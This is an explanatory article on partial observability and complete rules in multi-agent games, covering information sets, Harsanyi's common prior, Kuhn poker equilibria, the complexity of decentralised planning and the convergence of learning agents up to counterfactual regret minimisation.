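# Partial observability with complete rules in multi-agent games: what agents and planners can see, and how it affects learning

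## Knowing the rules and seeing the state

In many games and simulations, the rules are fixed and fully specified, but no participant sees the whole state of play, a condition called partial observability. A poker player knows the rules but cannot see the other players' hands. In a simulated economy, a worker might see only nearby squares and market prices, while a planner who sets taxes sees workers' incomes but not their skill. Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on what others decide, have worked on such situations since the 1940s. More recently, such games and simulations have become standard training environments for reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program (the agent) improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward.

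Limited sight affects how well agents play. It can also change what they learn, whether agents that learn together settle into stable behaviour, and how easily a person can later work out what they learned. Studying these effects requires separating ignorance of the rules from ignorance of the current state, which people tend not to distinguish in everyday speech.

### Complete and perfect information

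A game has *complete information* when the rules, the possible actions and everyone's payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that all the players know them, know that the others know them, and so on without end. A game has *perfect information* when every player who moves knows all the earlier moves, including moves by chance such as the deal of the cards. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967), the founding work on incomplete information, has a footnote warning against confusing the two terms.

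*Game Theory 2024*, a set of lecture slides (Endriss, 2024), gives two everyday examples. A buyer who haggles does not know the lowest price the seller would take, and so does not fully know the payoffs, which are part of the rules. A Battleship player knows the rules but not where the enemy's ships are.

Neither property implies the other, so all four combinations occur:

| | Players see everything that has happened | Players see only part of it |
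|---|---|---|
| **Players know the rules** | Chess | Phantom tic-tac-toe |
| **Players do not know the rules** | ARC-AGI-3 (a single-player test) | An unfamiliar card game, learned only from one's own hand |

Phantom tic-tac-toe is tic-tac-toe in which neither player sees the other's marks. A player who tries a square the opponent holds learns only that it is taken.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based video games for AI systems, reverses the arrangement by showing the agent the state of the game without telling it the rules. The agent has to work out both the goal and the mechanics without instructions (Chollet, 2026). OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that the agent receives the new frame as text and the current level after each action, but is told nothing about how the test will score it. Its view of the state may not be complete, since a game program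 may keep a counter that no frame displays. The games also have only one player, so they serve here as a contrast to multi-agent games. At the launch in March 2026, ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) put frontier AI at 0.26% and people at 100%. By early December, Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reported 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with a "provider adapter", which carries the model's reasoning over from move to move. On the standard test setup, the same model scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%.

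The card game in the last cell is what a guest faces when joining experienced players who don't explain the rules. The guest has to guess the rules and the other players' hands at the same time, and uncertainty about each makes the other harder to work out. If the guest loses a round, the opponent may have held a better card, or the guest may have misunderstood which cards are better.

### The model written out

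Research on learning with limited sight mostly uses one mathematical object, the *partially observable stochastic game*. The symbols below follow Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a long dictionary between game theory and reinforcement learning, with common symbols added for the observations and the opening draw. The game is a tuple, that is, an ordered list of parts:

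G = ⟨N, S, {Aᵢ}, {Oᵢ}, T, Z, {Rᵢ}, b₀, γ⟩

- N is the set of agents, numbered i = 1, …, n.
- S is the set of states. One state s describes the whole situation at a moment, including whatever the agents cannot see.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i. The agents' choices together make up a joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ).
- Oᵢ is the set of observations that agent i can receive.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the transition rule: the probability that the next state is s′ if the agents take joint action a in state s.
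- Z(o | s′, a) is the observation rule: the probability that the agents receive the observations o = (o₁, …, oₙ) when the game arrives in s′.
- Rᵢ(s, a) is the reward to agent i.
- b₀ is the probability distribution from which chance draws the first state.
- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one.

The nine parts together make up the rules, which stay the same from one play of the game to the next. An agent sees only its own observation oᵢ at each step, its own actions, and, during training, usually its own reward. It does not see s or the other agents' observations, and it may not see their actions. An agent can therefore know b₀ exactly and still not know which state was drawn from it. Its *policy* πᵢ chooses the next action, possibly at random, based on what the agent has seen and done.

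Endriss uses a three-card version of poker that is small enough to write out in full. Two players each put in a dollar and draw one card from a king, a queen and a jack. Player 1 either folds or bets another dollar. If Player 1 bets, Player 2 either folds or matches the bet, and then the higher card wins. A state in S is one of the six possible deals plus the betting so far. The opening distribution b₀ gives each deal a probability of 1/6, the transition rule T changes only the betting, and the observation rule Z shows each player their own card and the bets. The rewards are one dollar won or lost after a fold and two after a showdown. The rules are complete in the sense that they specify all of these parts.

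With a single agent, the tuple is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). If every agent receives the same reward, it is a *decentralised POMDP*, which Garrido-Merchán treats as the same object under another name.

### Information sets and simultaneous moves

Player 1, holding the queen, cannot tell whether Player 2 has the king or the jack. Those two deals form one of Player 1's *information sets*. An information set contains all the situations a player cannot tell apart, given what that player has seen and done. Formally, each player i has a relation ~ᵢ that groups indistinguishable points of the game tree. Endriss requires that the same player moves at every point in a group and has the same actions available, since otherwise the player could use the list of legal moves to tell the points apart.

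A policy must treat every situation in an information set alike. If both cards lay face up, Player 1 would face six distinct situations with two actions in each, and so would have 2⁶ = 64 ways to play without randomising. Seeing only their own card, they have three information sets and 2³ = 8 ways to play. The 56 excluded plans include "bet the queen against a jack and fold it against a king". Endriss describes games of imperfect information in general as ordinary game trees in which some strategies are not allowed.

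To choose well inside an information set, a player needs a *belief*, a probability distribution over the hidden state. Once Player 1 has seen the queen, two of the six equally likely deals remain, so Player 1 believes Player 2 is equally likely to hold the king or the jack. Player 2 will match a bet with the king, which cannot lose, and fold the jack, which cannot win. Betting with the queen therefore earns ½ · (+1) + ½ · (−2) = −½ dollar on average, while folding always loses one dollar, so Player 1 should bet. Player 1 needs to know the odds of the deal to form this belief and the payoffs to use it.

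The players so far forget nothing, which game theorists call *perfect recall*. Garrido-Merchán notes that for such players, an information set groups situations exactly as the agent's own record of actions and observations does. A learning agent with a short memory lacks perfect recall, so its information sets are coarser than the rules require. In an example from Endriss, a single player, Ann, picks left or right twice and wins if the picks match, but forgets the first pick before she makes the second. She always wins if she tosses a coin beforehand to choose between "left both times" and "right both times", but wins only half the time if she tosses a fresh coin at each pick. Kuhn proved in 1953 that for players with perfect recall, every plan randomised in advance has an equivalent that randomises decision by decision. This is convenient for reinforcement learning, where policies nearly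 always work decision by decision.

Information sets also explain why rock-paper-scissors counts as a game of imperfect information, even though it has no hidden cards. A game tree needs an order of play, so theorists have one player choose first and put all the resulting positions into a single information set for the other, who must then choose without knowing the first player's move. Endriss points out that this method can turn every game of simultaneous choice into a tree, which is not possible with perfect information. The prisoner's dilemma, which EconPort's *The difference between Complete and Incomplete Information* lists beside chess as a game of complete information, therefore belongs in the same cell of the table as phantom tic-tac-toe.

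The convention matters for simulations, where all agents commonly act at the same time step. Even if every agent sees the entire map, information is still imperfect, because no agent sees the others' current choices in time to respond. *Partial observability* is a stronger condition, in which an agent's observations do not reveal the full state, so some part of the situation itself must be hidden.

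### Who knows the rules

Complete information is a condition on what the players know. When the players are programs, "the players" is ambiguous because at least three parties could have the rules.

The modeller who wrote the game has them by definition.

The training algorithm may also have the rules. It runs beside a *simulator*, a program that carries out the rules and therefore holds the full state, whatever the agents see. Some algorithms only use the simulator to generate the next step and record the result. Others restart it from a chosen position, or work through every branch of the game tree using the exact probabilities. Endriss mentions the poker program Libratus, whose developers modelled poker as a tree with information sets and tried to compute an *equilibrium*. This is a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. An algorithm of this kind needs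 the rules from the start. Methods in between use a *centralised critic*, a value estimator that takes the full state as input, to guide training, and remove it before the agents act on their own.

The learning agent, usually a neural network, tends to start with no information about the rules. In three-card poker, it would receive numbers that encode a queen, have two possible outputs that happen to mean "fold" and "bet", and get a reward at the end of the hand. Its inputs don't include the rule that a king beats a queen or the fact that there are only three cards.

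In reinforcement learning papers, "complete rules" often means that only the modeller knows all the rules. Strictly, a game of complete information requires each player to know its own payoffs and to know that the others know theirs, and an untrained network meets neither condition. Researchers still tend to judge the trained network against the equilibrium of the complete-information game. That seems a fair standard for the end of training, but a poor result could mean either that the agent reasoned badly about what it could not see or that it never learned how the game works.

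Garrido-Merchán also distinguishes planning, which computes a solution from a known model, from learning, which approximates one from sampled play, and calls slipping from one to the other the most common source of confusion in the area. The monograph's example is a theorem that converts a cooperative game with hidden state exactly into a problem for a single decision-maker who tracks a probability distribution over what may have happened so far. Updating that distribution requires the transition rule T and the observation rule Z. The conversion is therefore sound for a planner, but an agent that knows neither rule cannot use it without further assumptions.

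### Harsanyi's hidden first move

The distinction between unknown rules and hidden state is also less sharp than it appears in the table, because Harsanyi found a way to model unknown rules as hidden state.

Harsanyi's problem was an infinite regress. Suppose two firms compete on price and neither knows the other's costs. Firm 1's best price depends on what it expects Firm 2's costs to be, on what it thinks Firm 2 expects Firm 1's costs to be, and so on through endless levels of expectations about expectations. With n players who each know their own payoffs, each player needs n − 1 expectations at the first level and (n − 1)² at the second. Each expectation is a probability distribution, and from the second level up it is a distribution over distributions. Harsanyi blamed this regress for the slow progress of the theory.

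He replaced the original game with one in which chance moves first, drawing a *type* cᵢ for each player before anyone sets a price. The type stands for everything private to that player: costs, financial resources, and how much the player knows about the rival. Each player sees only their own type, but all of them know the joint distribution R*(c₁, …, cₙ) from which the types came. Because the draw is now part of the rules, every player knows the rules in full and lacks only part of the draw's outcome. The new game is therefore one of complete but imperfect information.

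A made-up example shows how this stops the regress. Let each firm have low or high costs, and let R* assign probability 0.4 to both low, 0.4 to both high, and 0.1 to each of the two mixed cases. A low-cost firm then assigns probability 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8 to its rival having low costs, and a high-cost firm assigns 0.2. A low-cost firm can also work out what its rival believes about it. With probability 0.8 the rival has low costs and assigns 0.8 to the firm having low costs, and with probability 0.2 the rival has high costs and assigns 0.2. Every higher level of belief can be calculated from the same four probabilities.

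The device also handles ignorance of rules other than payoffs. When a player does not know which actions the opponent has, Harsanyi treats an unavailable action as an available one with a payoff so bad that nobody would choose it. He also treats ignorance of the physical consequences of actions as ignorance of payoffs.

The price of all this is an assumption. In the original game each player i has a subjective distribution Rᵢ over the others' types. In the new game a single R* has to reproduce all of them, so that

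Rᵢ(the others' types | cᵢ) = R*(the others' types | cᵢ)

for every player and every type. This is the *common-prior assumption*: differences in belief come only from differences in what people have observed. Harsanyi knew that it could fail and gave part of the work to games in which it does.

Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption under Incomplete Information*, distinguish two complaints against the assumption. If the players did start with the same information and then received private signals, a critic can say there is no good reason for their starting beliefs to match. The more radical complaint concerns cases where no such earlier stage existed. The two firms, for example, did not get their costs from a lottery. Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, says that the random draw is a metaphor. Several theorists have concluded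 that in these cases it is unclear what accepting a common prior would mean.

Bonanno and Nehring answer by restating the assumption without the lottery. Roughly, two players' beliefs fit a common prior if there is no aspect of those beliefs on which they openly disagree, each knowing the other's view. They take an example from the economist Faruk Gul. Ann and Bob (the names are added) have beliefs about whether it is raining. Ann knows whether it is. Bob does not, and gives rain a probability of either 0.4 or 0.5; Ann thinks the two equally likely, whatever the weather. Both know all of this about each other. No prior fits. Ann's even odds require the cases "rain, Bob at 0.4" and "rain, Bob at 0.5" to be equally probable, and likewise the two dry cases. Then rain would have to be equally probable whether Bob is at 0.4 or at 0.5, which contradicts Bob's own numbers. The open disagreement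 shows up in a suitably built bet:

| Case | Payment |
|---|---|
| Rain, Bob at 0.4 | 0 |
| Rain, Bob at 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Dry, Bob at 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Dry, Bob at 0.5 | 0.02 |

In every case, Ann expects this ticket to pay 0.11 and Bob expects it to pay 0.12, and both know this. The common prior assumption therefore rules out some combinations of beliefs. Real people may not satisfy it. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) is one attempt to do without the assumption, though most proofs in the field that an equilibrium exists still rely on it.

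The radical complaint has little force for poker and most simulated games, because a real shuffle or a random number generator produces the starting state, and the modeller can read b₀ in the code. The milder complaint still applies in a different form, since agents that have not yet learned b₀ may well act as if they had different priors.

Harsanyi's construction shows that the choice between "unknown rules" and "hidden state" is partly the modeller's. Endriss asks students whether poker is a game of imperfect or of incomplete information, and one can defend either answer by treating the opponent's hand as cards dealt by chance or as the opponent's private type. Garrido-Merchán observes that reinforcement learning researchers do the same thing when they treat an unknown parameter of a decision problem as part of the hidden state. Taken far enough, this approach would turn even ARC-AGI-3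 into a game with known rules, in which chance first picks one set of rules from a vast number of possibilities and the player doesn't see which.

### Why the distinction still matters for learning

The difference between the rules and the hidden state, which the formal trick removes, matters again when an agent learns by playing the same game thousands or millions of times. The rules are the same in every episode (one play from start to finish), so the agent can learn them by repetition, but the hidden state is drawn at random for each episode, so the agent has to infer it each time.

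An agent that starts three-card poker knowing nothing can learn from repeated play how often the opponent holds each card. After it has held the queen 10,000 times and seen the opponent's card each time, its estimate of how often the opponent holds the king has a standard error of about 0.5 / √10,000 = 0.005, so the estimate is almost certainly within about a percentage point of one half. This frequency is a fact about the rules, and the agent now knows it almost exactly. The next time it holds the queen, however, the chance that the opponent holds the king is still one half. Another million hands would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't reduce the agent's uncertainty about that particular card.

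An agent usually keeps its knowledge of the rules and its knowledge of the state in different places. Training can store facts that hold across episodes, such as the rules, in the weights of a neural network. Facts about only the present episode have to come from current observations and any memory the agent carries from step to step. An agent with no memory can learn the rules of phantom tic-tac-toe thoroughly and still lose track of which squares it has already found occupied.

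Whether an agent can learn a fact depends more on how long the fact stays fixed, compared with how long the agent has to learn it, than on whether it is called a rule or hidden state. In ARC-AGI-3, the rules are new to the agent in each game, as a hidden state would be, but they persist through that game's moves and levels, and successful systems exploit this. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that test guesses about the rules with short bursts of actions and keep confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files, without training their weights on the test games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules. Conversely, if each worker in a simulation kept the same hidden skill in every episode, a tax planner could gradually learn those skills as if they were part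 of the rules.

The rules do not specify the other players' policies and chance does not redraw them, yet an agent needs them to infer the hidden state. When Player 1 bets in three-card poker, Player 2, holding the queen, wants to know whether the bet comes from a king or a jack. If Player 1 bets every card, the king and jack remain equally likely, but if Player 1 never bets the jack, the bet must come from a king. Player 2 can know the rules completely and still not know which of these policies Player 1 follows.

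## Theory: what hidden state does to good play when the rules are known

*Kuhn poker*, which Harold Kuhn published in 1950, is small enough that we can calculate exactly how much a player's best move depends on the other player's policy. It has the same cards and stakes as Endriss's three-card game, but instead of folding at the start, Player 1 can check (decline to bet without giving up the hand). After a bet, Player 2 folds or calls (matches the bet). After a check, Player 2 can check or bet. If Player 2 bets, Player 1 folds or calls; otherwise, the higher card wins. The loser is down two dollars if someone called and one dollar otherwise.

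### Inferring a card from a bet

Take again the case in which Player 1 bets and Player 2 holds the queen. Going by the deal alone, the king and the jack are equally likely. Let k be the probability that Player 1 bets when holding the king, and j the probability that Player 1 bets when holding the jack. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives

P(king | bet) = ½k / (½k + ½j) = k / (k + j)

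Player 2 knows the two halves from the rules, but k and j come from Player 1's policy. If P is the chance of a king, calling earns 2(1 − P) − 2P = 2 − 4P dollars on average, while folding always loses one dollar. Calling and folding do equally well when P = 3/4, which happens when Player 1 bets the king three times as often as the jack.

| Player 1's policy | Chance of a king after a bet | Calling earns | Folding earns | Better reply |
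|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bets every king and every jack | 1/2 | 0 | −1 | Call |
| Bets the king three times as often as the jack | 3/4 | −1 | −1 | Either |
| Bets every king and never the jack | 1 | −2 | −1 | Fold |

In the middle row, a Player 2 who could see the card would call against a jack and fold against a king, for an average of ¼ · 2 + ¾ · (−1) = −¼ dollar. If Player 1 keeps the same policy, not seeing the card costs Player 2 an average of 75 cents each time.

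Player 1's policy depends on Player 2's in turn. With the jack, Player 1 loses one dollar by checking, since the jack cannot win a showdown and Player 1 would fold to a bet. Betting the jack is a bluff. Half the time Player 2 has the king, calls, and wins two dollars. The other half Player 2 has the queen and calls with some probability c. The bluff then earns

½ · (−2) + ½ · [c · (−2) + (1 − c) · 1] = −½ − (3/2)c

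When c = 1/3, this equals the −1 from checking. If Player 2 calls with the queen less often than that, Player 1 should bluff with every jack, and if more often, Player 1 should never bluff.

No pair of fixed plans is stable here. If Player 2 always folds the queen, Player 1 should bluff with every jack. Player 2 should then call with every queen, which makes bluffing a mistake, and once Player 1 stops bluffing, Player 2 should go back to folding. The players have to randomize to stop this cycle. In equilibrium, Player 2 calls with the queen one time in three, always bets or calls with the king, and bluffs with the jack one time in three after a check. Player 1 has infinitely many equilibrium policies, one for each probability j from 0 to 1/3 of bluffing with the jack. Player 1 then bets the king with probability 3j and always checks the queen, calling a later bet with probability j + 1/3.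 Under all of these policies, Player 1 loses an average of 1/18 of a dollar per hand.

The need for random play comes from having an opponent, not from hidden state alone. A single agent that remembers everything always has a deterministic policy as good as any random one, and so does a team with a shared reward, because the average result of a random policy can't exceed the best of the plans it mixes. But an opponent who knows a fixed strategy, or has learned it from past games, can exploit it, which is the reason *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) gives for randomising in a chess variant with hidden pieces.

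In a two-player *zero-sum* game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the rules alone are enough to compute a policy with a guaranteed average result. Player 2's equilibrium policy wins at least 1/18 of a dollar per hand on average, whatever Player 1 does. However, it earns less against weak players than a policy tailored to them would. If Player 1 never bluffs, for example, every call with the queen loses a dollar more than folding would.

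With three players, even this guarantee no longer holds. A four-card, three-player version of Kuhn poker has a family of equilibria in which Player 2 can shift winnings between the other two players without reducing its own. Player 1's result then depends on a choice that Player 2 has no reason to make one way rather than another.

### Why a position cannot be solved on its own

A chess program can take any position and search forward from it, ignoring the moves that led there. In Kuhn poker, when Player 2 holds a queen and faces a bet, only one decision remains and its payoffs are known, but the right choice depends on how often Player 1 would have bet with a different card. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) state more generally in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that the value of a decision depends on the policies players follow afterwards, what they did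 earlier, and what they would have done in circumstances that never arose.

A player's best decision with one card can depend on what the same player would do with another. Player 1 never holds the king and the jack in the same hand, but should bluff with the jack a third as often as it bets with the king. A program therefore can't work out how often to bluff with the jack without also deciding how often to bet with the king.

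Even a correct belief about the hidden card is not enough to play well. Suppose Player 2 knows that the chance of a king is exactly 3/4. Calling and folding then both lose a dollar on average, so a program that solves only this decision could just as well always fold. If Player 1 finds out, bluffing with the jack averages ½ · (−2) + ½ · 1 = −½ dollar, half a dollar better than checking. To work out that it should call one time in three, the program has to consider Player 1's earlier choice between checking and betting, which is no longer part of the current position.

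### How hard exact planning becomes

In Kuhn poker a person can do all this by hand. For larger games, computer scientists have measured how fast the work grows with the size of the game's description, assuming the planner knows all the rules. To make the problems comparable, they turn each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether any policy earns an expected reward of at least some number K, and then sort the questions into classes.

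| Class | Problems it contains |
|---|---|
| P | A computer can find the answer in *polynomial time*, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size |
| NP | A computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take far longer |
| PSPACE | A computer can find the answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |
| NEXP | A computer can check a proposed solution in *exponential time*, which can double with each unit added to the problem's size |
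| NEXP^NP | As for NEXP, except that the computer also gets free answers to NP questions while checking |

Each class includes the ones above it. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

Finding the best policy is P-complete for a single agent that sees the whole state. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that the problem becomes PSPACE-complete with partial observability and a limited number of steps. They also found that, even after unlimited computation in advance, an agent most likely could not carry out the best policy with moderate time and memory. For an agent that observes nothing, the problem is only NP-complete. Its plan is a single list of actions, whereas an agent that sees something needs an action for every sequence of observations it might receive.

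Garrido-Merchán counts these plans for an agent with two actions and two possible observations. After h steps there are 4^h possible histories, and there are 2^((4^h − 1)/3) deterministic policies for h steps. That is about two million policies for three steps, a 103-digit number for five, and a number with more than 105,000 digits for ten. If the number of steps has no limit and the agent does not discount later rewards, no algorithm can answer the question in every case, even approximately.

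Planning is harder still for a team of agents that share a reward but not their observations. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that for two or more agents this problem is NEXP-complete when the number of steps is smaller than the number of states, and at least that hard without this limit. The result holds even if the agents' combined observations would reveal the state exactly. Because P and NEXP provably differ, no polynomial-time method can exist for these problems. Bernstein and colleagues note that nobody had proved that P and PSPACE differ.

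The proof turns a jigsaw puzzle into a game. The puzzle has a square board, a set of tile types, and rules about which types may sit side by side or one above the other. Each agent learns the location of one of two randomly chosen squares and names a tile for it. The team is penalised if the answers could not belong to one correct tiling, for example if the agents name different tiles for the same square or clashing tiles for neighbouring squares. Because neither agent knows which square the other has, they can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if they worked out a correct tiling of the whole board beforehand and both answer from it. That board can be huge even if its description is short, since twenty binary digits are enough to specify a width of about a million squares, or about a trillion squares in total. A single agent that saw both squares would only have to name two tiles that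 fit together.

According to Garrido-Merchán, the problem drops to NP-complete if the agents' actions and observations do not affect one another, each agent fully sees its own part of the state, and only the shared reward connects them. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found algorithms that solve certain goal-directed team problems in polynomial time. They also found that letting the agents communicate leaves the worst case as hard as before in every class they studied. Garrido-Merchán remarks that a channel which makes all observations public turns the team back into a single planner. Both can be true if sending messages reduces the team's reward, since the worst cases then include tasks where sharing everything loses more reward than it gains.

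In *Competition adds complexity*, Goldsmith and Mundhenk considered two competing teams of equal size, with at least two agents each, playing for a number of steps equal to the length of the game's description. They proved that it is NEXP^NP-complete to decide whether the first team has policies that give every member a positive expected reward whatever the second team does. Roughly, a computer has to guess the first team's plan and then confirm that no reply defeats it. The paper leaves open the cases of one player against one and one against many. The theorem covers only deterministic policies, so it does not apply to the random play that Kuhn poker calls for.

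### Perfect recall and the size of the game tree

Two-player zero-sum games look much easier to solve. Koller and Megiddo (1992) gave an algorithm that finds a policy with the best guaranteed result in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, provided the players have perfect recall. Kuhn poker's full tree has only 55 nodes, including the deal and every possible ending, so a computer can solve it immediately.

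A game against an opponent appears easier than planning for one agent alone because the two results measure problem size differently. For the PSPACE result, size is the length of the tables that state the rules. For Koller and Megiddo's algorithm, it is the size of the whole tree of possible plays, which can be exponentially larger than the rules. For example, an agent with two actions and two observations per step has about a million possible ten-step histories.

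If a player lacks perfect recall, deciding whether that player can guarantee a given payoff is NP-hard, even relative to the size of the full game tree. The problem is harder still if both players lack perfect recall. The best policy may also need irrational probabilities. Imperfect recall helps explain why team games are hard to solve. One can treat a team whose members cannot talk as a single player who chooses for each member in turn, but this player has to forget what one member saw when choosing for the next.

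These results all concern exact solutions in the worst case, and particular games may have structure that makes them easier to solve. But better knowledge of the rules wouldn't remove the worst-case difficulty, because the theorems already assume that the planner knows them completely.

### Planning over what is public

The most successful remedy starts from what everyone can see. Imagine an onlooker at a game of Kuhn poker who sees the bets but no cards, and who knows both players' policies. Suppose Player 1 bets every king, one jack in three and no queens. Before the bet, the onlooker gives each of the six deals a probability of 1/6. After a bet, the probabilities are as follows:

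| Player 1 holds | Player 2 holds | Probability after a bet |
|---|---|---|
| King | Queen | 3/8 |
| King | Jack | 3/8 |
| Jack | King | 1/8 |
| Jack | Queen | 1/8 |

Researchers call such a distribution, together with the public record of play, a *public belief state*. Player 2 can work it out too. If Player 2 holds the queen, only the rows with that card matter, and the chance that Player 1 has the king is 3/8 ÷ (3/8 + 1/8) = 3/4, as before.

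At each public point in the game, a program that plans this way chooses a rule for every card the player might hold, rather than an action for one card. An example is "with a king call, with a queen call one time in three, with a jack fold". This lets the program consider decisions that depend on one another together. For teams, Garrido-Merchán describes an exact version in which an imaginary coordinator sees only the information the agents have in common and gives each agent a rule covering every private observation it might have, so the coordinator faces a single-agent problem.

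Against an opponent, the program also needs a safeguard, because always folding the queen still looks as good as any other choice at this public belief state. Poker programs therefore require that a new plan for the rest of the hand not give the opponent, with any card, a better result than the opponent could already get by playing differently earlier. In Kuhn poker, Player 1 gets −1 by checking the jack, so Player 2 must call with the queen at least one time in three to keep a bluff from doing better. Checking the king earns Player 1 an average of 7/6 of a dollar against Player 2's equilibrium policy. Betting the king earns 1 + c/2, where c is the probability that Player 2 calls with the queen, so Player 2 must also call no more than one time in three. Only c = 1/3 satisfies both limits.

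This approach can require a lot of computation because the rule needs an entry for every private situation. Kuhn poker has three cards and two-player Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible two-card hands, few enough for a program to store a probability for each. As Sokota and colleagues point out, the computation grows with the amount of hidden information, and in the board game Stratego the pieces have more than 10³³ possible arrangements. Complexity theory also limits how much a better conversion could help. If every team problem could be converted in polynomial time into a single-agent problem of moderate size, every problem in NEXP would also be in PSPACE, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

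### Common-knowledge sets

Counting hands understates the problem, because a player also has to consider what the opponent thinks possible, what the opponent thinks the player thinks possible, and so on. Many planning methods therefore work with the *common-knowledge set*, which Zhang and Sandholm define as the smallest set of histories that is commonly known to contain the true history. One can build it by starting with the true history and adding every history that either player could confuse with it, then every history that either player could confuse with those, until nothing new appears.

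Kuhn poker already shows how far this reaches. Write KQ for the deal in which Player 1 has the king and Player 2 the queen. The six deals form a ring:

KQ – KJ – QJ – QK – JK – JQ – (back to KQ)

Player 1 cannot tell KQ from KJ, Player 2 cannot tell KJ from QJ, and so on, alternating around the ring of deals. Suppose the true deal is KQ, so Player 1 has the king and Player 2 has the queen. Each player's information set contains two deals, and both players can rule out QK by looking at their own card. But QK is still in the common-knowledge set. Player 1 thinks Player 2 may have the jack. A Player 2 with the jack would think Player 1 may have the queen, and a Player 1 with the queen would think Player 2 may have the king.

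A deal that both players know to be false can still matter, because it affects what a player would do in another deal that the opponent has not ruled out. Standard methods therefore need to reason about the whole common-knowledge set, and often to list it. In two-player hold'em the set has at most about 1.6 million pairs of hands, which fits easily in a computer's memory. Poker also has special structure that lets programs work with the much smaller information sets, even when there are more players. In Fog of War chess, where players see only part of the board, Zhang and Sandholm calculate that common-knowledge sets can reach 10¹⁸ positions. Checking whether two positions belong to the same set may require listing much of it.

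Some earlier programs for hidden-information chess reduced computation by assuming that the opponent sees everything. Such a program doesn't need to model the opponent's beliefs, but under that assumption bluffing gains nothing. In Kuhn poker, for example, an opponent who could see that the bettor held the jack would always call.

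## Theory: when learning agents settle on an equilibrium

Agents that learn by trial and error may never reach an equilibrium, even if one exists and a planner that knows the rules can compute it. When several agents train together, each one keeps changing the situation the others are learning about. Theorists have proved that these changes eventually stop in some kinds of game, but hidden state makes such proofs harder to find.

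### Moving targets and cycles

Matching pennies is a simple example of how learning can go wrong when the opponent is also learning. Two players each put down a coin without seeing the other's. If the coins match, Player 1 wins a dollar from Player 2, and otherwise Player 2 wins a dollar from Player 1. If Player 2 plays heads with probability q, heads earns Player 1 an average of 2q − 1 dollars. Player 1 therefore gains an average of 60 cents by playing heads while Player 2 plays heads 80% of the time, but loses an average of 60 cents once Player 2 has learned to play heads only 20% of the time. What Player 1 learned about heads is then wrong, even though the rules haven't changed.

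Researchers call an environment that shifts in this way *non-stationary*. People who apply single-agent algorithms to games usually justify doing so by treating the other agents as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán points out that this is correct when the other agents keep their policies fixed but fails when they are learning too.

Hidden information creates a cycle in the players' best replies. If Player 2 could see Player 1's coin, Player 2 would always play the opposite side, and learning would end there. When the coin is hidden, Player 2's best reply to heads is tails, Player 1's best reply to tails is tails, Player 2's best reply to that is heads, and Player 1 then goes back to heads. In Kuhn poker, bluffing with the jack and calling with the queen follow the same cycle. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) warn in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information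 Games* that such cycles can leave a single-agent algorithm trained by self-play with a maximally exploitable policy.

Learning in small steps doesn't remove the cycle. Write x = 2p − 1 and y = 2q − 1, so that zero stands for a fair coin and Player 1 wins xy dollars on average. In gradient learning, each player shifts its policy a little in the direction that raises its own reward. With step size η, the updates are

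x ← x + ηy
y ← y − ηx

Each update multiplies x² + y², the squared distance from the equilibrium, by 1 + η². With infinitely small steps, the players circle the equilibrium forever. With η = 0.1, they spiral outward, and their distance from it doubles about every 140 steps until one of them is playing always heads or always tails.

An *entropy* penalty reverses the spiral. Entropy measures how random a policy is, and here it is highest for a fair coin. Suppose each player loses some reward for being less random than that, with a weight α. Near the equilibrium the penalty is about αx²/2 for Player 1 and αy²/2 for Player 2, and the updates become

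x ← x + η(y − αx)
y ← y − η(x + αy)

Each update now multiplies the squared distance by (1 − ηα)² + η². With η = 0.1 and α = 0.2, this factor is 0.9704, so the squared distance shrinks by about 3% per step and the players spiral in to the fair coin. With α = 0.05, the factor is 1.000025, and they still drift outward very slowly. To converge, the penalty's weight α has to be more than about half the step size η.

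### Averaging over the cycle

Players whose policies circle an equilibrium are rarely at it, but the average of their policies may be close to it. Several older algorithms rely on this. In *fictitious play*, from 1951, each player repeatedly computes a best reply to the average of the opponent's past policies. In two-player zero-sum games, the average policies converge to an equilibrium. Rudolph and colleagues note that with neural networks, each reply requires solving a whole reinforcement learning problem.

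*Counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), the standard method for poker, avoids computing full best replies. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007), in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced it. The *regret* for an action is how much more the player would have earned by taking it than by following the policies actually used. CFR keeps a separate regret for each action a at each information set I. After T rounds it is

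Rᵀ(I, a) = (1/T) · Σₜ wₜ(I) · [uₜ(I, a) − uₜ(I)]

Here uₜ(I, a) is the player's average payoff from taking a at I in round t and then following the current policies. uₜ(I) is the average payoff from following the current policies from I onward. The weight wₜ(I) is the probability that chance and the opponent would lead to I if the player were trying to get there. In the next round, the player chooses each action with a probability proportional to its regret, counting negative regrets as zero. If no regret is positive, the player chooses each action with equal probability.

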